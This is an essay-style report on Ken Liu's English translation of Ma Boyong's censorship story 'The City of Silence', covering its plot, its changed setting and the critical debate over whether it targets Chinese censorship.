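# Ken Liu's translation of Ma Boyong's "The City of Silence" and how English-language readers received it

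## The story and the changes made for its English version

"The City of Silence" is a short story by the Chinese novelist Ma Boyong about a state that limits its citizens to a shrinking set of permitted words. A Chinese magazine first printed it in 2005. English-language readers know it through the American writer Ken Liu's translation, published online in 2011 and in his anthology *Invisible Planets* in 2016. Some of these readers take it as a comment on censorship in the People's Republic of China, others as a warning about surveillance anywhere, and many first notice how much it owes to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They disagree about its target partly because the Chinese and English versions are set in different cities. Ma chose the original setting for political reasons.

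Ma, born in 1980 in Chifeng, Inner Mongolia, has written many books that play with history. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Ma Boyong* lists one about an ancient Chinese fleet that conquers the Maya, and a nonfiction account of the telegraph's arrival in China with clear parallels to the internet. According to the entry, the historical settings let him slip in political commentary that might otherwise get him into trouble.

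Liu was a programmer and then a lawyer before he wrote full time. In the New York Times profile *Why Is Chinese Sci-Fi Everywhere Now?*, Alexandra Alter (2019) describes how he moved from the city of Lanzhou to California at eleven and became a translator more or less by accident. The novelist Chen Qiufan had paid a company to translate one of his stories into English and asked Liu what he thought of the result. Liu thought little of it, offered to edit it, and ended up starting from scratch. He is now best known for translating Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, which in 2015 became the first translated novel to win the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. "The City of Silence" is one of his earliest translations, the third by date in his own list of those he has published.

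### The plot

In 2046, a programmer named Arvardan lives alone in a city that the English version identifies only as the Capital of the State. He works and has most of his contact with other people through a computer, and browsers open only approved sites. The streets are largely empty. Steven H Silver, reviewing the story in Black Gate's *A to Z Reviews*, finds it understandable that people stay indoors, since anyone who goes out must wear a Listener, a device that checks the wearer's speech for forbidden words.

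Arvardan remembers when people argued freely online, and out of nostalgia he applies for access to the bulletin board system (BBS), an old-fashioned kind of internet forum that the state now heavily restricts. Once he has access, he notices a series of clues that lead him to the Talking Club, a secret group that meets to speak without restriction. It gathers on Sundays in the fifth-floor flat of a woman called Artemis, behind lead curtains that block the state's listening devices. The other members are Lancelot, Wagner and Duras. Arvardan introduces himself as Wang Er.

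They talk there, and at every meeting the three men shout an obscenity about the authorities. The men know this does the authorities no harm, but they love the feeling of swearing. Duras read *Nineteen Eighty-Four* years ago and retells it from memory in weekly instalments. One Sunday the retelling reaches the scene in which the lovers Winston and Julia, alone in their hiding place, hear a third voice. Duras stops, and Artemis suggests leaving it there so that everyone has something to look forward to all week.

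Arvardan never hears the rest. A colleague disappears from work (he has been "shielded", the story's usual word for banning a term), and Arvardan inherits his project, which turns out to include software for a powerful new model of Listener. Then the heating in his building fails, and he falls badly ill and misses a meeting. When he is well enough to go back, he hides croissants and sugar from his sick ration in his coat to share. He looks up and sees Artemis's curtains drawn back and her window wide open, in a city so smoggy that nobody opens windows. He then sees a dish antenna along the street and recognises it as the machine he has been programming, which he knows lead curtains do not stop.

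Arvardan takes the bus home. Nobody comes to arrest him, perhaps because the others refused to give him up, or perhaps because they knew him only as a programmer called Wang Er in a city with thousands of programmers. Over the following weeks, words disappear from use faster and faster. Every post on the BBS now reads the same, so he decides to hand back his permit. Before leaving home, he checks the official list of words and finds it empty. On the way he meets Artemis, who is wearing a black uniform, looks ten years older, and stares straight through him. She comes closer and opens her mouth as if to speak, but he walks past her in silence and disappears into the crowd.

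In *Network Fantasies*, a chapter on Chinese science fiction and digital technology, Jessica Imbach finds a fatalistic attitude towards the future in the story, and nearly everything in this last scene supports her reading. The one exception is that Arvardan, as he faces Artemis, recalls an address, reflects that technology cannot yet shield thoughts, and considers a trip to the mountains, since he has nothing left to lose and somebody has to do it. This presumably points to the wider resistance that Black Gate's reviewer calls distant and ineffectual. The hope is slight, and Ma does not show whether Arvardan acts on it.

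### How the state controls language

When the story opens, the state already controls language tightly. At first it banned a list of words and permitted all others. When the filter blocked a word, citizens wrote another that readers would understand. The authorities added these substitutes to the list, people found new ones, and eventually the state reversed the rule by issuing the List of Healthy Words. Only the words on this list are legal, and the authorities update it every day.

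Under a blocklist, officials can ban a substitute word only after somebody has used it, whereas an allowlist automatically blocks misspellings and newly coined words that no official has heard of. The only way left to evade the censor is to give permitted words private second meanings, as people in the story do for a while. The censor can stop this only by removing those words from the list, which also takes them away from everybody who used them innocently.

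A complaint about a broken boiler illustrates the whole sequence. The early steps are invented, but the later ones happen to Arvardan in the story.

1. The state puts "boiler" on the blocklist. A tenant who types "the boiler is broken" cannot send the message.
2. The tenant writes "the big kettle in the basement is broken". The filter passes it and the neighbours understand. Within days, half the city is writing about kettles, and "kettle" goes on the blocklist too.
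3. The state switches to the List of Healthy Words. Now the tenant can invent as many names for the boiler as he likes and none of them will go through, because none of them is on the list.
4. The heating fails in winter. The authorities declare "warm", "boiler" and words of similar meaning sensitive for the time being, so Arvardan has no way to write to the heating company. He lies in bed in all his winter clothes with the computer's fan blowing on him.
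5. Four days later the radiators come back on and so do the words. People use them to send messages congratulating the authorities on such a prompt repair.

The last step is the nastiest and one of the funnier moments in the story, because it lets citizens mention heating only when there is nothing to complain about.

Lancelot sees this as a war, and predicts that the people's longing for freedom will eventually destroy the language, since each new evasion leads to the deletion of another word. This oddly puts some of the blame on the people, although the state does all the deleting. The plot does not quite fit his theory either, because the state later seems to delete words without provocation. After the Talking Club is gone, the secret codes grow rarer and most people give up and keep quiet, yet the list shrinks faster than ever, first by the hour and then by the minute.

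In the story, speech is harder to police than typing, and the authorities monitor it with devices called Listeners. The first Listeners are portable, and people pause between words so that the device can recognize them. These devices pick up only nearby speech, which is why a curtained room can defeat the system. The new model, the active Listener, sends out electromagnetic waves and detects the vibrations that voices cause in walls and windows. It can pick sensitive words out of a conversation from down the street. The authorities no longer have to wait for an alert and can check on anyone at any time. Once its antennas cover the Capital, people stop using portable Listeners, and speech in the street is subject to the same rules as the Web.

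Ma also shows the rules being applied where they serve no purpose. After the club ends, the authorities delete several words to do with conversation, and then the number 1984. Arvardan's internet access code contained those digits, so he receives a new code. Programmers must now keep illegal numbers out of their work, and his hours get longer. When he understands what has happened to his friends, he wants to vomit but cannot, because "vomit" is a sensitive word. He now censors himself even where no Listener could have caught him.

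### Publication history

The Chinese original, "Jijing zhi cheng", appeared in May 2005 in *Kehuan Shijie* (*Science Fiction World*), a magazine whose circulation Black Gate puts at more than 130,000. Imbach finds it unsurprising that fiction from the People's Republic seldom takes censorship, including online censorship, as a theme, and this story is one of only two examples she gives of stories that do.

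Liu's translation appeared on the World SF Blog in November 2011, though Liu dates it to November to December. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction classes it as a revised translation, so it does not follow the magazine text exactly. The story then appeared in the third volume of *The Apex Book of World SF*, a series edited by Lavie Tidhar, alongside fiction from Malaysia, Greece and elsewhere, according to Apex Publications' contents list. Author Wars' list of the story's editions dates that volume to 2014. *Invisible Planets* followed on 1 November 2016 from Tor in the United States, with a British edition from Head of Zeus.

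The stories published alongside "The City of Silence" probably affect how people read it. In the Apex volume it was one of many pieces of world science fiction, whereas every story in *Invisible Planets* is Chinese and the book is about contemporary Chinese science fiction.

### From New York to the Capital of the State

The magazine version is set in an alternative New York, which Alter says Ma used to avoid directly evoking China's suppression of free speech. For the English version, Ma and Liu worked to restore what Ma had originally wanted to convey, and they changed New York to the Capital of the State. Alter thinks this made the resemblance to Chinese censorship more explicit.

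If this is right, Ma censored himself, disguising a story about censorship to get it past the censors. Alter mentions no order from an editor or an official. By contrast, her profile reports that Liu Cixin had wanted to open *The Three-Body Problem* with scenes from the Cultural Revolution, but they were moved to the middle of the book because his Chinese publisher feared that the censors would object. When Ken Liu suggested putting them first in the translation, Liu Cixin told him that this had been his original plan. In both cases the English text seems closer to what the author wanted than the Chinese one does, but as far as anyone has reported, Ma made the concession unprompted.

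The New York setting was also a convenient disguise. Ma told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that when he first read science fiction, Chinese writers often gave their heroes Western names, set their plots abroad and wrote in prose that sounded translated. He was describing the genre and did not mention "The City of Silence", but a magazine reader in 2005 is unlikely to have been surprised by a programmer called Arvardan in an American city.

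Dust storms blow through Ma's New York, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes them as a hint that the city is really Beijing. The English version keeps this weather in its final scene, where the spring wind drives yellow sand between the tower blocks. A reader who knew Beijing could therefore have recognised the city under either name. The revision mostly helped readers who did not know Beijing and might have taken the New York setting literally. Black Gate's reviewer assumes that they would have, and describes the change as shifting the criticism from the West to China.

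Alter writes that the change of setting restored Ma's intention. Some online summaries cite her article for the claim that the new setting invites comparison with China more than Ma intended, but the article does not support this. The confusion is understandable, because Ma did mean to distance the 2005 text from China. He did so to publish it safely, however, and Alter treats that as separate from what he wanted to convey. This report follows her account because the summaries have no other source for theirs.

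Alter paraphrases what Ma wanted. She quotes Liu at length on other matters but doesn't quote Ma about the story, so her knowledge of his wishes may well have come from Liu. Her account fits the way Liu says he works. He told her that because the Chinese original is often very constrained, he asks his authors "how explicit do you want me to be", and they sometimes discuss what that would mean in practice. But no statement by Ma about the story has surfaced to confirm her account, either in the *Xinmin Weekly* interview or in any of the English-language sources.

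The change of setting is the only documented difference between the 2005 magazine text and the English version. A line-by-line comparison might reveal others.

Even in the restored setting, the Capital belongs to no named country, and its residents have names like Lancelot and Wagner. In the *Introduction* to *Invisible Planets*, Liu nonetheless credits Ma with "overt, wry political metaphors", although he also asks readers not to take the story as a straightforward attack on China's censors.

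## Ken Liu's case against a single political reading

Liu makes that request partway through a broader argument about whether anyone can describe Chinese science fiction as one thing. His title, "China Dreams", plays on the "Chinese Dream", President Xi Jinping's slogan for the country's development. He remarks there that texts about dreams always reveal something about the dreamer, the interpreter and the audience, and he spends much of the introduction on the interpreters.

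### The argument of the introduction

English-speaking readers always ask Liu how Chinese science fiction differs from science fiction in English. He thinks this is a bad question because fiction from Singapore, Britain and the United States varies too much to serve as a baseline, and a hundred American writers asked to define American science fiction would give a hundred answers. He describes each of his seven authors in a phrase to show how little they have in common. Only Ma's phrase, which is about political metaphors, mentions politics. Liu concludes that people who confidently define Chinese science fiction either don't know the subject or are presenting an opinion as fact. He does not consider himself an expert.

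Liu writes that someone who knows China only from Western news reports or from living there as a visitor is like a man who has glimpsed a fuzzy spot through a drinking straw and claims to know what a leopard is. He argues that such readers fill in the rest with Western hopes and "fairy tales about Chinese politics". They look for Chinese writers who oppose their government in the way the West would like, and this kind of "subversion" may become "an interpretive crutch".

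Liu gives three examples of stories that readers may be tempted to reduce to a single political reading. They might read "The City of Silence" as an attack on China's censorship apparatus. In Chen Qiufan's "The Year of the Rat", unemployed graduates hunt escaped, genetically engineered rats, and readers might see only a criticism of Chinese education and the labour market. Xia Jia's "A Hundred Ghosts Parade Tonight" is about a boy who grows up among mechanical ghosts in an abandoned tourist attraction, and readers might reduce it to a metaphor for the state's seizure of land for development.

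Liu urges readers not to imagine that Chinese writers have the political concerns a Western reader would like them to have, which he calls "at best arrogant and at worst dangerous". He thinks these writers are saying something about "all of humanity, not just China". He grants that China has a long tradition of voicing dissent through literary metaphor, but says this is only one of the reasons people write and read. The others he lists include globalization, the environment, family, love and the grandeur of science, as well as freedom, rights and language play, which all matter in Ma's story.

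Liu uses a limiting word in each of the three examples. He objects to reading Ma's story as a "straightforward" attack, to reading Chen's "only" as social criticism, and to attempts to "reduce" Xia's. He ends by regretting a focus on geopolitics "alone", and the phrase "not just China" still includes China. Liu therefore objects to readers who think "The City of Silence" is only about Chinese censorship, or who use Ma to support the Western side of a quarrel, but not to those who think the story is partly about that censorship.

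Liu's argument has two weaknesses. He warns against generalizing about Chinese writers, but does so himself when he says that they address all of humanity. He also doesn't mention an important difference between his examples. Readers have to decode the rats and the ghosts to find the labour market and land policy, whereas Ma's plot is about censorship from beginning to end. The only open question is whose censorship it is, and the introduction offers no alternative to the tempting reading.

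Liu later gave a good reason to doubt that the attack is straightforward, though he didn't apply it to Ma. The literary scholar Jing Tsu interviewed him in early 2019, and in Tsu's *Paper Animals* he says that Western readers wrongly imagine Chinese censorship as a set of specific rules. Specific rules are easy for writers to get around. Officials instead issue vague guidelines, and everyone below them has to guess what these mean. Each layer of government, and then each publisher, is cautious, so more material becomes doubtful at each level. Liu says the system's real power comes from this uncertainty.

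In Ma's Capital, Arvardan can look up the List of Healthy Words and know exactly what he may say that day. The story is therefore a rather inaccurate portrait of how censorship affects a Chinese novelist. It is much closer to Chinese social media, where, as Alter notes, software automatically censors posts that contain banned words.

### The headnote and the choice of story

Liu wrote a short headnote for each author in addition to the general introduction. The Frumious Consortium's blog review *Invisible Planets edited and translated by Ken Liu* (2020) quotes a sentence from the headnote on Ma (p. 151). In it, Liu says that Ma handles an encyclopedic knowledge of Chinese history and traditions with ease, and that this makes "his most interesting works" a challenge to translate.

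That is a slightly awkward thing to print before a story that requires hardly any knowledge of Chinese history. It suggests that English-language readers first met Ma through a story that worked easily in translation rather than through his best or most typical work. Liu's general introduction supports this, since he says he favoured stories he considered accessible in translation. For contrast, Alter mentions "The First Emperor's Games", Ma's satire in which China's first emperor is addicted to video games. Liu included it in his second anthology, *Broken Stars* (2019), with a warning that some readers might need to make liberal use of Wikipedia.

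Virginia Conn, then a doctoral candidate in comparative literature at Rutgers University, reviewed the anthology for the Los Angeles Review of Books. Conn (2019), in *Wherever You Go, There You Are*, credits Liu's "introduction" with pointing out that "The City of Silence" is not typical of Ma. In the same sentence, she calls the story almost impossible to resist reading as a satire of Chinese censorship laws, a reworking of Orwell, or both. Liu's introduction to the anthology, "China Dreams", contains neither remark, so she probably meant the headnote.

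The first remark fits the sentence about Ma's most interesting works, so Conn most likely had the headnote in mind. *Ken Liu Will Keep an Open Mind* supports this, because in it Tobias Carroll asks Liu about warnings in "several of the introductions", which implies that the headnotes contain some too. The second remark is harder to trace because Conn uses no quotation marks and may have switched from Liu's opinion to her own halfway through the sentence. If Liu did write it, he conceded on the page before the story that most readers would find his advice very hard to follow.

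### A theory of reading

While promoting the book, Liu made much the same case in an essay for the magazine Reactor, then called Tor.com. He argues that a society's fiction rests on an "invisible framework", the story its people tell themselves about who they are. Readers have frameworks too, and he calls the usual Western one for Chinese science fiction "narrowly political". He says Americans find dystopias and rivalry in Chinese stories because they think of China as a dystopia and a rival. He warns equally against the opposite mistake of treating Chinese people as so alien that every exotic detail confirms a fantasy. He told Carroll that readers with such expectations will probably not enjoy the stories much, since they will only have their prejudices confirmed.

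The *Reactor* essay also shows how poorly Ma's story fits Liu's general claims. Asked what makes these stories Chinese, Liu proposes a sense of imbalance, that some parts of society move too fast and others too slowly. He illustrates it with four stories, none of them Ma's. He adds that the visions in the book are dystopian for some people and utopian for others. That describes Hao Jingfang's "Folding Beijing" well, since three classes take turns occupying the same ground, but not Ma's Capital of the State, where nobody seems to enjoy life.

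Not everyone in the anthology shared Liu's emphasis. The book closes with an essay by Xia Jia, who holds China's first doctorate in science fiction. Newsweek's profile of Liu, excerpted by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, quotes her view that readers can take the country's science fiction from the 1990s onwards as "a national allegory". Liu responds in the profile that the problems behind the stories are just as common in the West. He mentions petty bureaucracy, making a living, educating one's children and adjusting to rapid change, but not censorship.

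Liu gave his fullest account three years later in a guest post for the magazine Locus, *Is It Possible to Learn About China by Reading Chinese Science Fiction?* (2019). He recalls reading a Chinese translation of the novelization of *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial* as a boy. He suspected that Halloween was made up, and he thought the Speak & Spell, an electronic spelling toy, was magic. He missed the book's commentary on the bleakness of suburban life and its retelling of *Peter Pan*. He thinks footnotes would not have helped, because he lacked the shared experience that the book assumed. In his view, Western readers of Chinese science fiction are now in the same position, except that Wikipedia and the news make it easier for them to believe they have the context.

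In Locus, Liu reaches a milder conclusion than in "China Dreams", where he asked readers to resist a temptation. He says they can apply their own frameworks, provided they admit it and don't mistake the result for what the original readers saw.

This is sensible advice, but it does not settle what "The City of Silence" is about. If Western readers miss things that Chinese readers would catch, some of those things may well concern China. For example, Tor/Forge Blog's *Discussion Questions* (2018), a reading guide from the anthology's publisher, says that many of the tricks Ma's characters use to get around the censor come from real Chinese internet users, though such tricks are "certainly not limited to China". A reader in Beijing in 2005 might have recognised them at once, while a reader in Boston would have taken them for inventions. Given Liu's theory, the Boston reader should avoid overconfidence,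 but neither reader has a reason to think the story is about the whole world rather than about China.

### Protecting the authors

When Alter interviewed him in 2019, Liu's reasons for caution were his writers' safety and the risk of overstepping as a translator, which have little to do with how to read well. He called his work "a very tricky dance" of getting a writer's message across "without painting the writers as dissidents". China has jailed dissident writers, and he often worries about the safety of the people he translates. He does not live under the same pressures, so he tries not to say things that could cause them trouble. He also told her that it is easy to start explaining what an author meant or should have said, and he considers it very dangerous to replace the author's voice with his own.

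Alter found Liu evasive on only one subject, the political implications of his translations. She asked whether an English edition had been risky for Baoshu. His novella runs recent Chinese history backwards through the Tiananmen protests and the Cultural Revolution, and it has not been printed in China. Liu paused and said he was glad he could bring the work out. By then he also had reasons of his own to be careful. China had denied him a long-term visa that year without explanation, and copies of his recent translations that his American publisher sent to writers there had not arrived.

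He could also be blunt, as he was in April 2019 on a panel with Chen Qiufan at the Museum of Chinese in America in New York. The official Chinese line, he said, was that science fiction is about imagination and the future. "In reality, much of the most interesting science fiction is much more subversive," he said, calling it a wry commentary on what was happening in society.

Liu meant something different by subversion here than in "China Dreams", so he was not reversing himself. In 2016 he warned against looking for subversion "in the pro-West sense". The writers he praised in New York subvert their own government's picture of their society, which they can do without siding with anyone abroad. He had already acknowledged this kind of subversion when the anthology came out. In November 2016 he told Quartz that the West projects its idea of a dystopian China onto the country's science fiction,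 but also that readers could find a subversive commentary on political oppression in Chen's work.

He was franker still with Tsu, telling her that Chinese writers become masters at alluding to the present through history and to the truth through metaphor, with just enough deniability to satisfy the censor, and that their readers learn to decode them. He said a story might be publishable only after someone had replaced "Beijing" with "Washington, DC" throughout, even though everyone could still recognise Beijing. Ma's New York looks very much like an example of this. By Liu's own account, then, the first readers of such a story would have searched it for a hidden comment on China.

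Liu probably meant the caution in "China Dreams" mainly as advice about reading, not as a way to protect Ma. He put the words "China's censorship apparatus" in the same sentence as the story's title, and a few paragraphs earlier he called Ma's political metaphors "overt". Someone whose main concern was to keep Ma out of trouble would probably have left both out. The caution could still have helped Ma if anyone in China had accused him of attacking the state in a foreign book, because he could have pointed to his translator's statement that this was too simple a view.

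The introduction to *Broken Stars* is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In it, Liu repeats that his selection does not represent Chinese science fiction, but he drops the warning about political readings. The book came out in 2019, when he thought the political climate had become much worse, and it includes Baoshu's novella. If the warning had been mainly a safety measure, he would have had more reason than before to include it. But he may have decided by then that saying nothing was safer than issuing a denial.

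There is much better evidence that Liu meant his caution as advice about reading than that he meant it to protect the authors. He gives this advice in essays and interviews over three years, and he applies it to his own boyhood misreading of *E.T.*, where nobody needed protection. Concern for the authors was probably a second motive, and would help explain why he says so little about what Ma's story does mean. But he doesn't say in any of these pieces that he wrote the caution for Ma's sake.

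### How reviewers took the request

Several reviewers repeated Liu's advice, and some kept its qualifiers. LeFebvre's review of *Invisible Planets* in Shelf Awareness reports that Liu warns against taking the stories as "mere metaphors" for Chinese politics. It praises their universal appeal but does not discuss Ma's story. Fantasy Literature's review of the anthology grants that some of the stories contain political commentary but agrees that it would be a disservice to assume they can all be reduced to it. The reviewer follows the advice strictly when she discusses Ma's story. She describes the state's control of words, compares the story with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and wonders what will become of the next generation, without ever mentioning China.

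The A.V. Club's *The invaluable Invisible Planets introduces the world of Chinese sci-fi* cites a different part of the introduction, Liu's warning against generalizing from so small a selection, and credits him with being "careful not to over-interpret". The review opens with a line from "The City of Silence" about websites beyond the State's borders, which people in the story consider an urban legend, and leaves its interpretation to readers.

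Others doubted that the advice would work or that it was complete. A reviewer for the English-language magazine That's predicted that some people would treat the book as representative of Chinese science fiction "despite the translator's best intentions". Stephanie Chan, in Strange Horizons, quotes Liu's line about all of humanity but answers that the stories belong to a cultural context "that cannot be ignored". She calls them "both about China and not about China at all", and suggests that readers who can't put their preconceptions aside should at least examine them now and then. Liu quoted this suggestion in the *Invisible Planets Launch* post on his website, and it is close to the position he later took in Locus.

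Unlike these reviewers, Conn tested Liu's advice on "The City of Silence", the story he had named first. She accepts his general point and agrees that reading the anthology through a Western lens risks "seeing only what one wants to see". But she finds that the story seems immediately understandable to Western readers who know Orwell and believe they know about Chinese censorship, which makes it "all too easy to read in a manner the translator insists it not be".

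Conn overstates Liu's position, since in "China Dreams" he discourages a simple version of the China reading but doesn't forbid any reading. Her observation still counts against this milder position, because a Western reader can so easily read Ma's story as being about China. A reader who knows nothing about land policy will probably not see it in Xia's ghosts, but anyone who has heard of Chinese internet censorship will think of it within a page or two of Ma's story. Conn then turns to Hao Jingfang, whose stories she likes best in the book and whose work, she writes, "is allowed to speak for itself".

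## Reviewers and scholars who read the story as being about China

Critics writing in English linked "The City of Silence" to Chinese censorship before *Invisible Planets* was published and before Liu had cautioned readers about such interpretations. In August 2014 Alec Ash, a writer and editor based in Beijing, wrote a post about Chinese science fiction for the London Review of Books blog. Its title, *Healthy Words*, comes from the List of Healthy Words in Ma's story.

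### Readers in China

Ash's post includes rare information about Chinese readers. He reports that people had been reposting the story in various places online since a recent crackdown on web freedom, which included measures the previous summer against "rumour spreading" on the microblogging service Weibo. Some readers evidently still thought the story worth sharing nine years after publication. If they had the magazine text, they also had to look past its New York setting to see the connection.

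Ash's single sentence about the reposts is the best evidence that the China reading did not start with foreigners, but Ash doesn't say how many people reposted the story or what they wrote about it. Reposting is also weak evidence of how people interpreted the story. A person can buy *Nineteen Eighty-Four* after a surveillance scandal at home without thinking that Orwell had that scandal in mind.

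The rest of the post makes it more plausible that Chinese readers saw their own country in the story. The novelist Chan Koonchung told Ash that Chinese intellectuals had long used history as a fable about the present, and that younger writers now use science fiction for this. Ash also describes a satire posted on a social media site, in which an upgrade to the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China, becomes self-aware and censors keywords uncontrollably. By the last entry, dated 2025, the only term left online is "sensitive word". Ma's story ends in roughly the same way, but the satire explicitly names the Chinese system it is about.

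Ash wrote that the political charge of Chinese science fiction "shouldn't be exaggerated", because most of it is straightforward tales about robots and aliens. Many of these appear in *Science Fiction World*, whose readers are mostly schoolchildren and college students. The same magazine printed Ma's story, which Ash discussed next and seems to have regarded as an exception. His warning counts against calling the whole genre dissident, but it does not weaken his reading of this story.

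### The arguments for the China reading

Four years later, Ash (2018) made a fuller case in *The Fantastic Truth About China*, his review of *Invisible Planets* for the New York Review of Books. He calls the new science fiction "in many respects the most biting mode of social and political commentary in China". He considers much of the genre escapism for engineering students, but says its more literary writers use it like a Trojan horse to get truths past the censors.

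He quotes Liu's caution and agrees that many of the stories raise questions about technology or about divisions in societies around the world. But he says others, "like their ancestors of a century ago", also comment clearly and critically on the places they came from. The ancestors he means are writers such as Liang Qichao, who in 1902 imagined a reformed future China in the hope of changing the China of his day, and Lao She, whose *Cat Country* (1932) is about cat-like Martians who adopt an ideology called "Everybody Shareskyism".

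This is a real reply to Liu, because Chinese writers were using science fiction to criticise China long before Western readers took an interest. But Ash slightly misstates Liu's point. He presents Liu as warning against reading the stories "too literally", when Liu was objecting to readers who project their own hopes onto them. The history of the genre also can't show that any particular story belongs to this tradition, so Ash's case for "The City of Silence" depends largely on what he finds in Ma's text.

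He says the tricks that the story's characters use to disguise banned words are familiar to any Chinese web user. He traces Arvardan's false name, Wang Er, to the dissident novels of Wang Xiaobo, and says Ma set the original in New York "to obfuscate the point about Chinese censorship".

The disguised spellings are stronger evidence that the story is about China than Ash suggests. Liu's publisher pointed out that people elsewhere disguise words too, which is true of a spelling like "pol/itic$". But Ash also quotes "政itics" from the translation, which replaces the start of "politics" with a Chinese character. Only someone who reads Chinese would understand it, so the people of the Capital presumably read Chinese even in the English version.

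Arvardan's choice of name works in a similar way. The other men in the Talking Club go by Western names, but when Arvardan is asked to introduce himself among people who can say anything they want, he picks a Chinese name from a Chinese novelist. Few English-language readers will notice, as Liu's theory of missing context would predict, but in this case the context they miss brings the story closer to China.

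Ash published his explanation of the New York setting the year before Alter published hers, so he didn't get it from her profile. Neither quotes Ma, and both may have heard the explanation from the same person. Ash writes that Ma "reverted" the setting to the Capital of the State, which suggests that the story was set there before it was moved to New York.

Ash writes that words in the story "are added to the blacklist until all language is forbidden", but the story's state uses an allowlist, as he correctly says in the paragraph before. The mistake helps his case, because Chinese social media companies use blocklists and it makes Ma's state look more like China's than it is.

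Astrid Møller-Olsen's *Data Narrator*, an essay in the academic journal SFRA Review, contains the closest scholarly reading of the story. Møller-Olsen, then at Lund University, compares how three Chinese writers imagine digital spaces. She calls "The City of Silence" a parable that combines images from Chinese internet censorship with Newspeak, the shrunken official language in Orwell's novel. She also likens the Talking Club's illicit sharing of books to a practice of the Cultural Revolution, when young people the state had sent to the countryside copied banned fiction by hand and passed it around. The comparison suits Duras well, who retells *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from memory.

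Her sources may matter more than her argument. She worked from a private Chinese manuscript that the scholar Mingwei Song helped her obtain, and she lists it as the "uncensored version". The label implies that the magazine printed a censored version, but it doesn't show who censored it. Ma may have made the concession that Alter describes on his own, or an editor may have been involved.

Møller-Olsen quotes Liu's translation and gives the manuscript's Chinese for key terms. The "appropriate authorities", who issue all the orders in the Capital, are *youguan bumen* in Chinese, a stock phrase in Chinese official announcements for a government body that nobody wants to name. Chinese readers would know it from the news. Møller-Olsen does not comment on the phrase, but it is among the strongest evidence for the China reading, because it shows that the bureaucratic tone came from Ma rather than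 his translator.

The same issue of SFRA Review carries a conversation between Loïc Aloisio and Gwennaël Gaffric, who translate Chinese science fiction into French. Aloisio says translation can be a way to publish versions closer to what an author first had in mind, and gives "The City of Silence" as his example. He calls the English version "quite different from the Chinese one" and closer to Ma's vision. He gives no details, but "quite different" would be a strong phrase if only the city's name had changed. His comments and Møller-Olsen's together make it likely that the magazine text differs from the English in other ways too.

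Neither translator wants to generalize from this. Gaffric says it would be too restrictive to treat Chinese science fiction as a game of cat and mouse with the censors, and Aloisio calls it very simplistic to reduce the genre to dissent. Gaffric adds that French publishers keep asking for "Chinese" dystopias, although there are not many. If English-language publishers have similar tastes, their readers will see a story like Ma's as more typical of Chinese science fiction than it is.

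### Reviewers who take it for granted

Other reviewers offer no such evidence. *Even what doesn't happen is epic* (Richardson, 2018), in the London Review of Books, gives the story half a sentence. Richardson writes that readers could find dissent in some of the stories in *Invisible Planets*, both from the Chinese government and from the speed of the country's industrialisation. His first example is Ma's, "which critiques the stifling effect of government censorship". He is tentative about the stories as a group, but he states his reading of Ma's outright and does not explain why he takes its government to be China's.

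He is more cautious about Liu Cixin, the subject of most of his review. He says that inferring a novelist's politics from the novels is always problematic, then spends the rest of a long paragraph weighing what Liu Cixin's trilogy implies about revolution, the state and foreigners. He had much less room for Ma, but he also seems to have thought the matter too obvious to need discussion.

Black Gate's reviewer, Silver, does cite the change of setting from New York as a reason to read the story as being about China. He finds it a strange story to come out of China, given the Western belief that Chinese censors stop anything resembling criticism of government policy. But the change alone doesn't place the city in China. A reader has to assume that, most likely because the author is Chinese. Gaffric complains of this habit in American responses to *The Three-Body Problem*, where he thinks critics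 confuse what a book contains with where its author comes from.

The American writer Joel Kotkin gives the most openly political version of this reading in his Quillette essay *Chinese Science Fiction's Disaster Dystopias* (2020). He describes how police in Xinjiang use facial recognition to follow Uighurs on a watchlist, and he cites a government plan for more than 400 million surveillance cameras. He then writes that "this new reality permeates Chinese science fiction" and gives "The City of Silence" as his first example.

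Ma published the story fifteen years before Kotkin's essay, so it can't be a response to the surveillance that Kotkin lists. Kotkin partly recognises this when he says that Ma "foresees" attempts to restrict speech to healthy words, which makes the story a prediction rather than a reaction. He also uses the story to support his larger argument that China is the most profound challenge to liberal values since the Cold War. Liu had warned in 2016 against enlisting Chinese writers on the Western side of a quarrel, and Kotkin's essay is the clearest example of this among the responses to Ma's story. It is possible to read the story as being about China without Kotkin's larger argument, as Ash does.

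James Kidd considers the China reading, but his comments on Ma's story are closer to the general one. In The National's *Book review*, he says Arvardan's life on a highly regulated internet "feels eerily similar to our own", and that the story's warning about constant vigilance online applies as much to us as to Ma's characters. He then calls it "tempting, perhaps too tempting" to treat such plots as thinly veiled critiques of China. He gives in to the temptation with "Folding Beijing", asking what else a reader is supposed to do with a story that folds the country's capital up by social class, but adds that just as many stories in the book resist so narrow an interpretation.

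### Western fears of a Chinese future

Conn returned to the story a year after reviewing the anthology, in her introduction to the SFRA Review issue that includes Møller-Olsen's essay. The issue is about Sinofuturism, the practice of imagining China as the place where the future is happening, or the future itself as Chinese. Conn (2020), in *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction*, explains that Western observers mostly applied the idea to China from outside, whereas Afrofuturism came from the people it describes. Chinese writers and artists have since taken over the label for their own purposes.

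Conn argues that Chinese science fiction writers know that Western media portray their country as a place of repression and censorship, and that they have to respond to this picture for foreign readers to understand them. Some do so by "writing directly to the negative visions of a Chinese future" that are most common in the West. She names two works, Chen Qiufan's novel *The Waste Tide*, about electronic waste, and "The City of Silence".

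Conn's reading is unusual among those that take the story to be about China, because it makes the story partly about what foreigners think of China. It is also hard to reconcile with how Ma first published the story. In 2005 he was writing in Chinese, for a magazine read mostly by young people in China, and he set the story in America. No English translation appeared for six years. Conn's account fits the English version better, because by then Ma and Liu were preparing the text for foreign readers, though if Alter and Aloisio are right, they were restoring what Ma had originally wanted. Conn's 2019 review had described how Western readers tend to interpret the story, and here she credits Ma with having planned for those readers.

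Her comment on the story hardly depends on China. She says the story shows online message boards and speech under the same censorship as print, and so disproves the hope that people would be exceptionally free to express themselves online. Internet users in many countries once had that hope.

Imbach, who studies Chinese digital culture, wrote about the story in a chapter of *Digital China* (2024), which she also edited. She pairs it with Zhang Ran's "Ether", in which nanobots spread disinformation and people talk in secret by drawing characters on each other's hands. Ash and Gaffric also connect the two stories. Imbach presents Ma as one of the few writers in the People's Republic to take up censorship at all, but she doesn't argue that the state in his story is China.

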